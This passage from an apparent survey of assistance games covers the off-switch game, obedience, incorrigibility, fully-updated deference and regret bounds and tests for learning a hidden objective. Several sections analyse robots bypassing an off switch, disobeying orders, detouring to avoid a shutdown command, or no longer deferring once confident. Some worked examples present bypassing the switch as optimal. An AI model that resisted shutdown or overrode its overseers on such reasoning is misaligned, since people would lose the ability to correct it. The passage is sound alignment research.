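Now suppose the robot can infer from the person's choice which third of the range contains θ: two staples for the lowest third, one of each for the middle, and two paperclips for the highest. If she makes two staples, the robot's mean for θ is 1/6 and it makes 90 staples, which is the right decision for every θ in that third. Regret arises only in the middle third. At θ = ⅓, for example, the robot makes a mixture worth 50, when 90 staples would have been worth 60.

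The paper gives payoffs for this example but not regrets. The regrets in the table are calculated from those payoffs by comparing the robot's output with that of a robot that knows θ.

| What the robot learns first | Expected regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 | 40 |
| Which third of the range contains θ | 1.1 | 10 |
| Which half contains θ | 0.3 | 5 |
| Whether θ is below 41/92, above 51/92 or in between | about 0.0001 | 0.1 |

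A robot learns the halves from an expert who ignores it and makes two of whichever item she prefers. The odd-looking fractions in the last row come from the optimal solution of the game. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes a mixture worth 50. She should switch when 92 staples in total are worth the same as 51 of each, which happens at θ = 41/92.

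Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that expert demonstrations are not generally the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects them, and they found the same in a simulated navigation task. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to depart from the behaviour that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes.

### The off-switch game

The same research group used an assistance game to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from the worry that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. She knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

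- act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth E[U], the average of U under its belief;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

A rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of either alternative, and it is strictly greater if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. The robot gains by waiting because the person's decision gives it information about U. If the switch went off at random, it would provide no such information, and the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

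In an invented case, the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that U is +10, and the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. Acting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If the robot waits, she permits a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so waiting is worth 7.6 − 0.2 = 7.4.

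| | 60% sure, rational person | 95% sure, person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the person | 6 | 7.4 |

In the right-hand case, the robot should bypass the switch under the regret standard. A robot that knew U would average 9.5, so acting has an expected regret of 1.0 and waiting has one of 2.1. With this belief, deferring has lower expected regret only if the person errs less than about 9.5% of the time. The 60%-sure robot would still wait for somebody who erred up to 43% of the time.

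Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present this as a feature of the model. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also work out the balance for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, the advantage of waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

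where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows and as her decisions track the value of the action more closely. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

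Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that designers make a robot less useful to the person if they try to secure its deference by making it more uncertain about the objective than the evidence warrants. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, however, is difficult to correct.

### Obedience and its price

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a longer interaction in which the person gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. They define the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows the order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying.

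"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. If she makes mistakes, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders can do better than one that takes each order literally. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when it is the best one she could have given. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn from her noisier orders.

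These results assume that the robot has the right model of what the person might care about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked some relevant features of her preferences disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still ended up with the full advantage over an always-obedient robot. So it is safer to include too many features than too few.

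The same paper proposes a way to detect missing features. It uses a robot that acts on whichever objective makes the person's orders most probable, ignoring any prior belief. Such a robot will follow her first order whenever at least one objective in its set makes that order the best choice. If it would refuse many first orders, its set of objectives is probably too small. The robot therefore obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in the simulation, and checks how often its estimate from each order alone would have led it to comply. If the rate is low, it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

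Complete obedience is a doubtful goal anyway. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that always does what people ask is not useful and may be unsafe. They add that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should sometimes reject a machine's non-compliance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires a machine not to interfere with shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, since other behaviour may be desirable elsewhere. It also drops an earlier requirement that machines must not cause their own shutdown, because it might be better for a machine to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

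### Errors in the machine's model

Designers want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the off-switch theorem gives no protection in those cases, because it assumes the robot's belief is correct.

In his first game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. This robot always takes the risky action, whatever the person orders and whatever it believes about θ. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50. Even if the person gives perfect orders, the average result across all games is about −1.

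Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty robot understands the command but treats it as advice about θ, and shutting down isn't the better choice for any value of θ. The result changes if engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The person can then order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot tries to take the risky one anyway. This strategy earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

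The hard-coded command is a constraint in the sense used for physical safety, and it has a weakness safety engineers would recognise, which is that a robot can avoid the states where it works. In Carey's next game, the faulty robot takes a detour to do this. A large reward for shutting down makes the correctly working robots shut down too, so nothing gets done. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expected from carrying on works if the detour carries a slightly larger penalty than the direct route, but fails if the penalty is slightly smaller.

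Carey wants a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify and which still works if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. He thinks an assistance game could include one, but he doesn't give a design. He thinks the trial period of Milli and colleagues would not be enough. If the robot's world model treats a good action and a bad one as one category, the robot could watch the person choose the good action every time, conclude that it predicts her perfectly, and then perform the bad one forever.

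*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this conditional obedience is desirable, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a flaw, as Carey holds. The theorems are compatible with both views. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should if it knows what the person privately knows, knows what she has observed, controls its own shutdown, and serves someone who never asks it to shut down when she would be better off if it kept running. Carey's faulty robot does not meet the first condition, and the toddler does not meet the last.

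### When the machine has finished learning

Another objection applies even if the code contains no errors. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that a machine defers to people because they know something about its objective that it does not, but that it can do even better by learning what they know. Once it has learned all it can from watching them, it is "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer.

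In the article's example, an AI plans to cover the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People can teach it the colour but not that they don't want the paperclips, because none of the objectives it considers allows for that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had identified a related limitation in the off-switch game, where the person's decision is the only source of information. They write that if there are other sources, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

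The tidying robot shows how early a machine can stop deferring to a person. Asking the person about her papers leads to a regret of 1, and shredding papers that she needs leads to a regret of 30. If the robot believes with probability p that the papers are rubbish, the average regret from shredding them is 30(1 − p). Asking is therefore better only while p is below 29/30, so a robot that is 97% sure will shred them without asking.

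A defender of assistance games can correctly reply that a robot that has learned the true θ has no reason to keep asking. Its choices have no regret, and a person who overruled it would be making a mistake by her own standards. But a robot that has confidently learned the wrong objective also stops asking, and its behaviour at that moment looks the same to the person. The defence therefore depends on Θ containing the true objective and on the robot having the right model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. If either condition fails, more observation can make the robot more certain without making it right.

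### When the machine knows things that the person does not

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows and also knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may bypass the switch even when the person is perfectly rational, both want the same thing, and neither has made an error.

One of their examples concerns an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

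| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which type of code she is approving. On version 1.0 the average is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. With full information they could reach 2, so always deferring has an expected regret of 1. The best joint policy, in which the assistant sometimes bypasses her, reduces that to 0.25.

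Garber and colleagues prove that if one player's observations add nothing to what the other knows, the better-informed player can safely make every decision. They also show that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. It now asks only about the other type, so she can infer from being asked which type of code she is dealing with.

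More communication can have the same effect. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen, there is an optimal solution in which it always defers. If it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Some of the results still hold when the person ignores what the assistant's question implies, so they don't all depend on clever coordination. All of them assume that there is no penalty for using the person's attention, which Garber and colleagues note the original off-switch results also require.

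### Reading actions as signals

A robot can also be impossible to correct simply because it takes people's actions too literally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and so assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. The paper then shows how to remove the problem in one class of assistance games.

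The example is a building task with two possible shapes. The person and the robot have stacked one block on another and will each place one more. The compact shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The person wants the compact shape, and the robot gives that shape a probability of b. She puts her block at the side.

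Somebody working alone on the compact shape would certainly have done that. Somebody working alone on the tall shape would have done it half the time. Bayes' rule therefore gives the compact shape a new probability of

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

The robot's belief cannot exceed this value after one action, however rational it assumes the person to be. The robot will help with the compact shape only if its updated belief is above ½, which requires b to be above ⅓. If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to ⅓, and the robot puts its block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that she wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side. Both choices produce the tall shape, so she cannot get the compact one she wants.

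Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects the person to choose her action based on how a literal robot would react. Suppose the literal robot usually picks the response that looks best but occasionally picks the other. A person who wants the compact shape should put her block at the side, since that gives the robot some chance of doing the same, and a person who wants the tall shape should put hers on top. Both actions used to be equally good for the person who wants the tall shape, but a block on top makes the literal robot certain of her goal and so less likely to respond wrongly. A robot that reasons this way can take a block at the side as a clear signal for the compact shape. For any nonzero b, its belief in that shape approaches 1 as the person approaches perfect rationality.

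The method is guaranteed to work in games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call *action-separable*, where each objective has signalling actions that no other objective shares and signalling does not reduce the person's reward. They prove that in such a game the resulting pair of policies is optimal for the whole game, and the team does as well as if the robot had known the objective from the start. The paperclips game does not qualify, because a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward by signalling. When the method applies, its running time is proportional to the number of objectives times the number of actions each player has, so it avoids the heavy computation that assistance games usually need.

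They tested the method by computing the robots' beliefs in the block-building task for a range of starting beliefs and levels of human rationality, and report no trials with people. The literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling as predicted, while the other robot's belief approached certainty, even when it started at 1%. The calculations also show that the signal can be weak. If the person expects the literal robot to make very few mistakes, her two options look almost equally good, and she must be exponentially more precise in choosing between them.

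"Corrigible" here means that the person can steer the robot to any objective in Θ within one step, which is a narrower meaning than in the argument about off switches. The person still can't steer the robot to a shape it has never considered, so Carey's objection still applies.

Real people may not send such signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism that robots which expect teaching are more sensitive to mistaken assumptions about people. They reply that these robots respond more to what the person does, and so give her more control, whether or not the assumption is accurate. A calculation from their payoffs shows that this control can come with higher regret. Suppose b is 0.2 and the person builds as if she were alone. The literal robot fails her whenever she wants the compact shape, for an expected regret of 0.4. The signal-reading robot fails her whenever she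 wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, for an expected regret of 0.8. The signal-reading robot does worse on average with this person, but only it would let her have the compact shape.

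## Bounds and tests for regret against a hidden objective

The assistance-game theorems describe how an ideal robot would behave, but an engineer who has built a real one wants to know how much regret it has. Nobody can calculate the exact figure without knowing θ. However, engineers can sometimes prove that regret is small under every objective in some set, and this proof covers the hidden objective as long as the set contains it. They can also test a finished robot with questions that a badly aligned robot would get wrong.

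### Copying an expert

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of this kind for a robot that learns from an expert's demonstrations. They describe each state by k *features*, numbers between 0 and 1 that record facts such as whether a car has just hit another. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and that the robot knows the features but not the weights. If μ lists how often each feature occurs on average under a policy, with later occurrences discounted, the value of the policy is w·μ, where w is the list of weights. The gap between the expert's value and the robot's therefore satisfies

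|w·μ_expert − w·μ_robot| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_expert − μ_robot‖,

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. The right-hand side contains the length of w but not its direction, so the engineer doesn't need to know which features the person likes.

Suppose a housekeeper's expected counts are 4 for tidy rooms and 1 for moved stacks of paper, and the robot's are 3.9 and 1.2. The distance between the two lists is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.224. If w has length 1, the two values differ by at most 0.224 whatever the person wants. The loss is 0.1 for someone who cares only about tidy rooms and 0.2 for someone who minds only about her papers being moved. It reaches the limit of 0.224 for a person with weights of about 0.45 for tidy rooms and −0.89 for moved papers. If her weights were ten times larger, the limit would be 2.24.

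This bound compares the robot with the expert, not with the best available policy. If the housekeeper falls 3 points short of the best policy, the robot's regret could be as high as 3.224.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a matching policy without knowing the expert's weights. It starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list, and looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list. It stops when the widest margin is ε or less. The robot can pick a policy at random from the list at the start of each run, with probabilities that make its average counts match the expert's. The weights the algorithm finds may be very different from the expert's, because many sets of weights explain the same behaviour.

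The robot also has to estimate the expert's counts from a limited number of demonstrations. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's theorem shows that about 35,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.224. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since a few demonstrations brought the robot close to the expert in their grid-navigation experiments.

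Abbeel and Ng also tried the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm produced a recognisable copy of every one, including a style whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the demonstrator scored 0.117 on the collision feature and the copy scored 0.133. For somebody who wanted collisions, this policy might have very low regret, although it fails the physical standard completely. In the style that prioritised avoiding collisions, the demonstrator had none and the copy scored 0.0001. Feature matching controls averages, so it can't guarantee zero collisions. Abbeel and Ng never specified a true reward for any of the styles, so they could not report the regret.

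The features are the weak point. If the housekeeper puts papers in a drawer and the robot puts them in the shredder, both may count as one moved stack. Abbeel and Ng prove that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features fail to capture. They describe this as graceful degradation, which is fair when that part is small, but here it is most of what the person whose papers were shredded cares about.

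### Minimising the largest possible regret

A robot with no expert to copy can still limit its regret if it knows roughly what the person wants. It chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a set Θ of objectives, a criterion known as *minimax regret*:

min over π of max over θ in Θ of [V∗(θ) − V^π(θ)].

Suppose a tidy room is worth 1 point and moving a stack of papers subtracts c points, where c could be anything from 0 to 2.5. The robot can choose from three policies.

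| What the robot does | Rooms tidied | Stacks moved | Regret if c = 0 | Regret if c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies thoroughly | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Tidies carefully | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Leaves all papers alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each policy's regret is largest at one end of the range, so these two columns are enough. Tidying carefully has the smallest maximum regret, 1.5, and the engineer can guarantee that bound against the best of the three policies without learning c.

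Questions can tighten the guarantee. The robot might ask whether the person would accept one moved stack in exchange for one more tidy room. If she says no, c is at least 1, and leaving the papers alone has no regret. If she says yes, c is at most 1, and the robot can guarantee a regret of at most 1. The guarantee depends on c lying within the assumed range. If c is really 20, tidying carefully has a regret of 19. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applied minimax regret to sequential decisions with imprecisely known rewards.

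### Counting surprises

A robot can also narrow down the objective by making mistakes and having the person correct them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a robot that works for the same person on a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parallel parking. The person adds a hidden reward that stays the same across tasks, such as her dislike of boxing in the neighbours' cars. The robot proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's regret is more than ε, she is surprised and shows the robot the best policy; otherwise she says nothing.

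The total number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),

where d is the number of unknown weights. The result holds for any sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary has picked to confuse the robot. With two weights and an ε of 0.1, the limit is 48 surprises. With ten weights it is 1,064, and making ε ten times smaller then raises it only to 1,571. Doubling the number of weights to 20, with ε still at 0.1, would raise it to more than 4,300.

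The proof works like guessing a number by repeatedly halving the range. The robot keeps a region of possible weights, shaped like a stretched ball, and acts as if the weights at its centre were correct. When the robot surprises the person, her policy must be better than the robot's under the true weights, though no better under the central ones. This rules out the half of the region on the wrong side of the centre. The robot then fits a new stretched ball around the remaining half. The new ball's volume is smaller than the old one's by at least a fixed proportion. Corrections never rule out weights very close to the true ones, so the volume can't shrink forever, and the surprises must stop.

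Amin and colleagues also prove that, against an adversary, the number of surprises must grow at least in proportion to d ln(1/ε), whatever algorithm the robot uses. The upper limit they prove for their own algorithm grows faster, roughly with d², so a better algorithm may exist. If the robot can design the tasks, it can search for all the weights at once, and the number of demonstrations it needs no longer depends on the number of weights.

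In these versions the person evaluates and demonstrates whole policies, which few people could do. Amin and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which she watches the robot, stops it when it takes an action clearly worse than another it could have taken, and shows what to do from that point. She has to start there because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach the situation the robot got wrong. The robot collects several corrections before it updates its region because a single run can be unrepresentative. In this version, the limit on mistakes grows roughly with 1/ε².

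The bound counts surprises without regard to how harmful each one is. If the person reviews a plan before the robot carries it out, she loses only the time it takes to correct it, however terrible the plan. If she corrects the robot as it works, one of the 48 surprises could be the robot shredding her papers. A mistake also counts only if she notices it. Amin and colleagues suggest that a poor policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise that it is poor. That is convenient for counting surprises but fits poorly with the regret standard, because a poor policy leaves her worse off whether or not she notices.

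### Regret for a person and an assistant together

In an assistance game, the person's own actions also determine how well the pair does, and a group that includes Russell has extended the idea of regret to both players. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, consider a game that lasts T rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The *assistance regret* is

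α × (the total reward of the best joint policy in hindsight) − (the total reward they earned),

where α is a number up to 1. A joint policy consists of a rule for the person, who turns preferences into actions, and a rule for the assistant, which turns her actions into responses. "In hindsight" means that the comparison uses the one pair of fixed rules that would have earned the most on the preferences that actually occurred.

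Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose regret, with α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and the effect of the number of actions. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to T^(1/2), which is the best possible. Ignoring the same factors, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without a code and 0.01 with one.

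The factor α still matters after the shortfall has disappeared. If the best joint policy earns 0.9 per round, the theorem guarantees only 0.57 per round in the long run. The pair could earn 0.33 less than the best joint policy in every round and still have low assistance regret.

An example with buttons shows why they can't guarantee more. Suppose the person has two buttons and the assistant has many responses, each of which would satisfy some of her possible wishes. Designing the best joint policy means choosing the two responses that together satisfy the most wishes. This is the *maximum coverage problem*, which is hard when there are many buttons and responses. A simple method picks the response that satisfies the most wishes, then the one that satisfies the most remaining wishes, and so on. With k buttons, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best achievable result.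 After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, from below as k grows.

Finding a solution guaranteed to achieve more than 63% of the best possible value is NP-hard. An efficient method for it would also solve every problem in NP, a large class that includes many problems with no known efficient method. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee in assistance games would imply RP = NP, meaning that efficient programs that use random choices could solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe this is false. The limit applies to the worst case, so the problem may be much easier for a particular household.

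The same structure makes the 63% achievable. Even with 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion joint policies. But a given response helps less when added to a larger repertoire, and some algorithms use such diminishing returns to avoid checking every combination.

The two players must also coordinate. The person's algorithm repeatedly computes a good joint policy from her past preferences and carries out her half, while the assistant learns its half by trial and error. The proof splits their regret into the loss from imperfect joint policies and the loss while the assistant adapts to each new policy. Low regret therefore requires her algorithm to change policy rarely and the assistant to adapt quickly. The shared code helps the assistant adapt faster because she can use a sequence of actions to announce a new policy.

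Two assumptions limit what these results show about a hidden objective. The first is that the assistant sees the reward it earned after each round, though not the preference. The tidying robot receives no score, and much of the difficulty would disappear if it did. The second is that the person follows her algorithm, but people do not choose what to say to an assistant by solving an optimisation problem over their past preferences.

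The positive theorems allow preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. If an adversary can choose each preference after studying the players' past behaviour, there are games in which no algorithm succeeds. In one of these, the person has three possible preferences but only two signals. The best fixed policies would succeed at least two-thirds of the time, but the adversary can limit the players to succeeding half the time, a loss of at least one-sixth of a point per round. Real preferences rarely change in such an adversarial way, but they do respond to what assistants do, and the theorems don't cover that.

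### Testing a finished robot

Engineers who can't prove anything about how a robot learned may still be able to test the result. Brown and colleagues compare this to a driving test. They aim to find a short set of questions that engineers can put to any robot and that only an ε-value aligned robot, as defined earlier, will answer correctly.

Their exact tests assume that the robot is *rational*, which means that it always acts optimally for some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features it shares with the tester. Suppose the person in the minimax example gives a tidy room 1 point and a moved stack −2. Her best policy is to leave the papers alone. A robot with weights u for rooms and v for stacks will certainly do the same if 2u is greater than both 3u + v and 4u + 3v, which simplifies to

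u + v < 0 and 2u + 3v < 0.

Each inequality removes half of the plane of possible weights, and the region that satisfies both is the *aligned reward polytope*. A robot with weights 1 and −3 is inside it, but one with weights 1 and −0.5 is outside because it would move one stack to tidy another room. In general, each state gives an inequality for every pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action, but many are redundant and the tester can drop them.

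Brown and colleagues show how many questions the tester needs, depending on what the robot can answer:

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed for exact alignment |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | at most k, the number of features |
| Its values for chosen states and actions | at most k(m + 1), if an action can lead to at most m different states |
| Which of two courses of events it prefers | usually few, and two in the island example below |
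| What it does in a chosen state | no finite number is enough |

In the island example, a robot has to cross a small grid without entering the water. It answers two questions, one about whether it would rather reach the goal or keep walking, and one about whether it would rather walk on land or in water. A rational robot that answers both correctly is exactly aligned in that grid.

Watching the robot act gives weaker evidence, because its choices may be partly random. A robot that takes a wrong action 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in that state without an error. More trials make an undetected fault less likely but cannot rule it out. A tester who could read the exact probability of each action in every state could verify the robot exactly in a small world. The impossibility result applies when the tester can only sample the robot's actions, as is usual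 with learned systems whose workings nobody understands.

Brown and colleagues therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing the states in which to check the robot's actions. In simulated grids, the most accurate rule was to take states from demonstrations designed to teach the reward function as efficiently as possible, but it still passed some misaligned robots. Asking the robot about its weights or preferences produced no errors, as the theory predicts for rational robots.

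Passing a test in one environment guarantees little about another. A robot with weights −1 and 0 passes the paper test even though it counts tidy rooms as bad, because it also picks the policy with the fewest tidy rooms. In a house with no papers, it would not tidy. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments are enough to determine ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward function, provided the tester can build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it. The actions, the way the world responds and the discount factor can all differ.

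The proof uses the fact that if the robot's reward is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the person's in every state, its regret can't exceed ε in any state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an ε of 1, this condition requires the two rewards to agree to within 0.005. Checking this is easier than learning the robot's reward from scratch, because the tester already knows what the reward should be.

However, she knows it only if she can write down her reward function. The exact tests, including the one with two environments, therefore detect a faulty robot but don't make the objective easier to state. For people who can only say which of two outcomes they prefer, Brown and colleagues build an approximate test from a set of these preferences. They tried this in a driving simulator. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 preferences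 collected. In a pilot with real people's preferences, a test was right 72% of the time.

The drop from 100% to 72% is the paper's most informative result for anyone who hopes to use such a test on a real robot, although a pilot is weak evidence. Unlike the simulated person, the real people may not have had a fixed reward function. The theorems also assume that a robot's answers and behaviour come from the same reward function, so they give no protection against a dishonest or confused robot that describes one set of preferences and acts on another.

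### Choosing among a language model's answers

A similar problem arises when a language model writes several answers to a question and a scoring model picks one. The scores are a proxy for an answer's true quality, which is the hidden objective here. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) defines *inference-time regret* for a given prompt as the average true quality of answers from the best possible method, minus that of answers from the method in use.

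The most common method is *best-of-N*, which takes the highest-scoring of N answers. More cautious methods choose at random but favour higher scores, making each answer's probability proportional to either an exponential function of its score or the score itself. To compare the methods, suppose three answers have scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.5. In one case the scores are accurate. In the other, the top-scoring answer is worthless and the scoring model has rated it wrongly. The exponential rule uses e^(10 × score), and regret is measured against the best of the three answers.

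| Method | Chance of choosing the top-scoring answer | Regret if the scores are accurate | Regret if the top answer is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Exponential weighting | 73% | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Proportional weighting | 42% | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Hsu, Lei and Chen prove an upper limit on the regret. The limit rises with the error in the scores, with how far the selection method departs from the model's usual answers, and with how rarely the model produces the best answers. It falls as the selected answers score higher. This explains why sampling more answers can backfire. The scores rise, but the selection relies increasingly on extreme scores, where errors tend to be worst.

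The limit can be useless as a guarantee for a particular prompt. If quality runs from 0 to 1, regret can never be more than 1. But if the single best answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing, the term for rarity alone is about 32 times the sum of the score error and the typical size of the scores. With a score error of 0.1 and typical scores of 0.5, that term is about 19. The formula also contains the average error of the scores against true quality, which a developer with a hidden objective can't measure.

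They use the analysis to design a method that adapts to each prompt. If many answers have scores near the maximum, it moves towards proportional weighting, because there are more chances to pick an overrated answer. If high scores are rare, it moves towards exponential weighting, so as not to miss an outstanding answer. (They call the first case a heavy tail and the second a light tail.)

The tests used three language models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions whose answers a program could check. As N rose to 1,024, the accuracy of best-of-N typically improved and then fell, although its scores kept rising. Proportional weighting avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive method also avoided the fall, and it reached higher accuracy than proportional weighting. The results were similar for open-ended instructions, where another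 model's ratings stood in for true quality.

The method is less reliable with fewer than about 50 answers, because its estimate of how the top scores are distributed becomes noisy. A more basic limitation is that this estimate uses only the proxy scores. The method would therefore be equally conservative with an accurate scoring model and an easily exploited one if both gave the same spread of scores.

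## Proofs of what cannot be learned about the objective

Guarantees of low regret assume that the machine's set of objectives Θ contains the true one, and most also assume that the machine knows how a person's behaviour reflects what she wants. Several groups have studied what happens without these assumptions and found that behaviour alone can leave the objective almost completely undetermined, and that a machine with a nearly correct proxy for the objective can still do great harm. Each result has a reply, but the replies vary in strength.

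### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

The basic problem is that many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

The person in the earlier example gains 1 point for a tidy room and loses c points for each stack of papers moved. If she won't move a stack to tidy one more room, c is at least 1, but it could be 1.2 or 100.

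One reply is that the ambiguity often doesn't matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this precise by grouping reward functions that would produce the same data. A robot that only needs a good policy can tolerate the ambiguity if all the reward functions in a group have the same optimal policies. In the person's own house, the best choice is to leave the papers alone for every c above 1.

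The ambiguity does matter if the robot moves to a house where one stack blocks the way to three rooms, because the best policy there depends on whether c is above 3. But the observer could watch her in that house too, and watching optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments removes this kind of ambiguity. The observer would then know the reward function except for an added constant and a positive scale factor, neither of which changes what a robot serving one person should do.

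### When mistakes look like preferences

These replies assume that the person acts optimally, but people forget things, plan badly and have systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the ambiguity is much worse when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

They split the person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into a policy and includes all her skills, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

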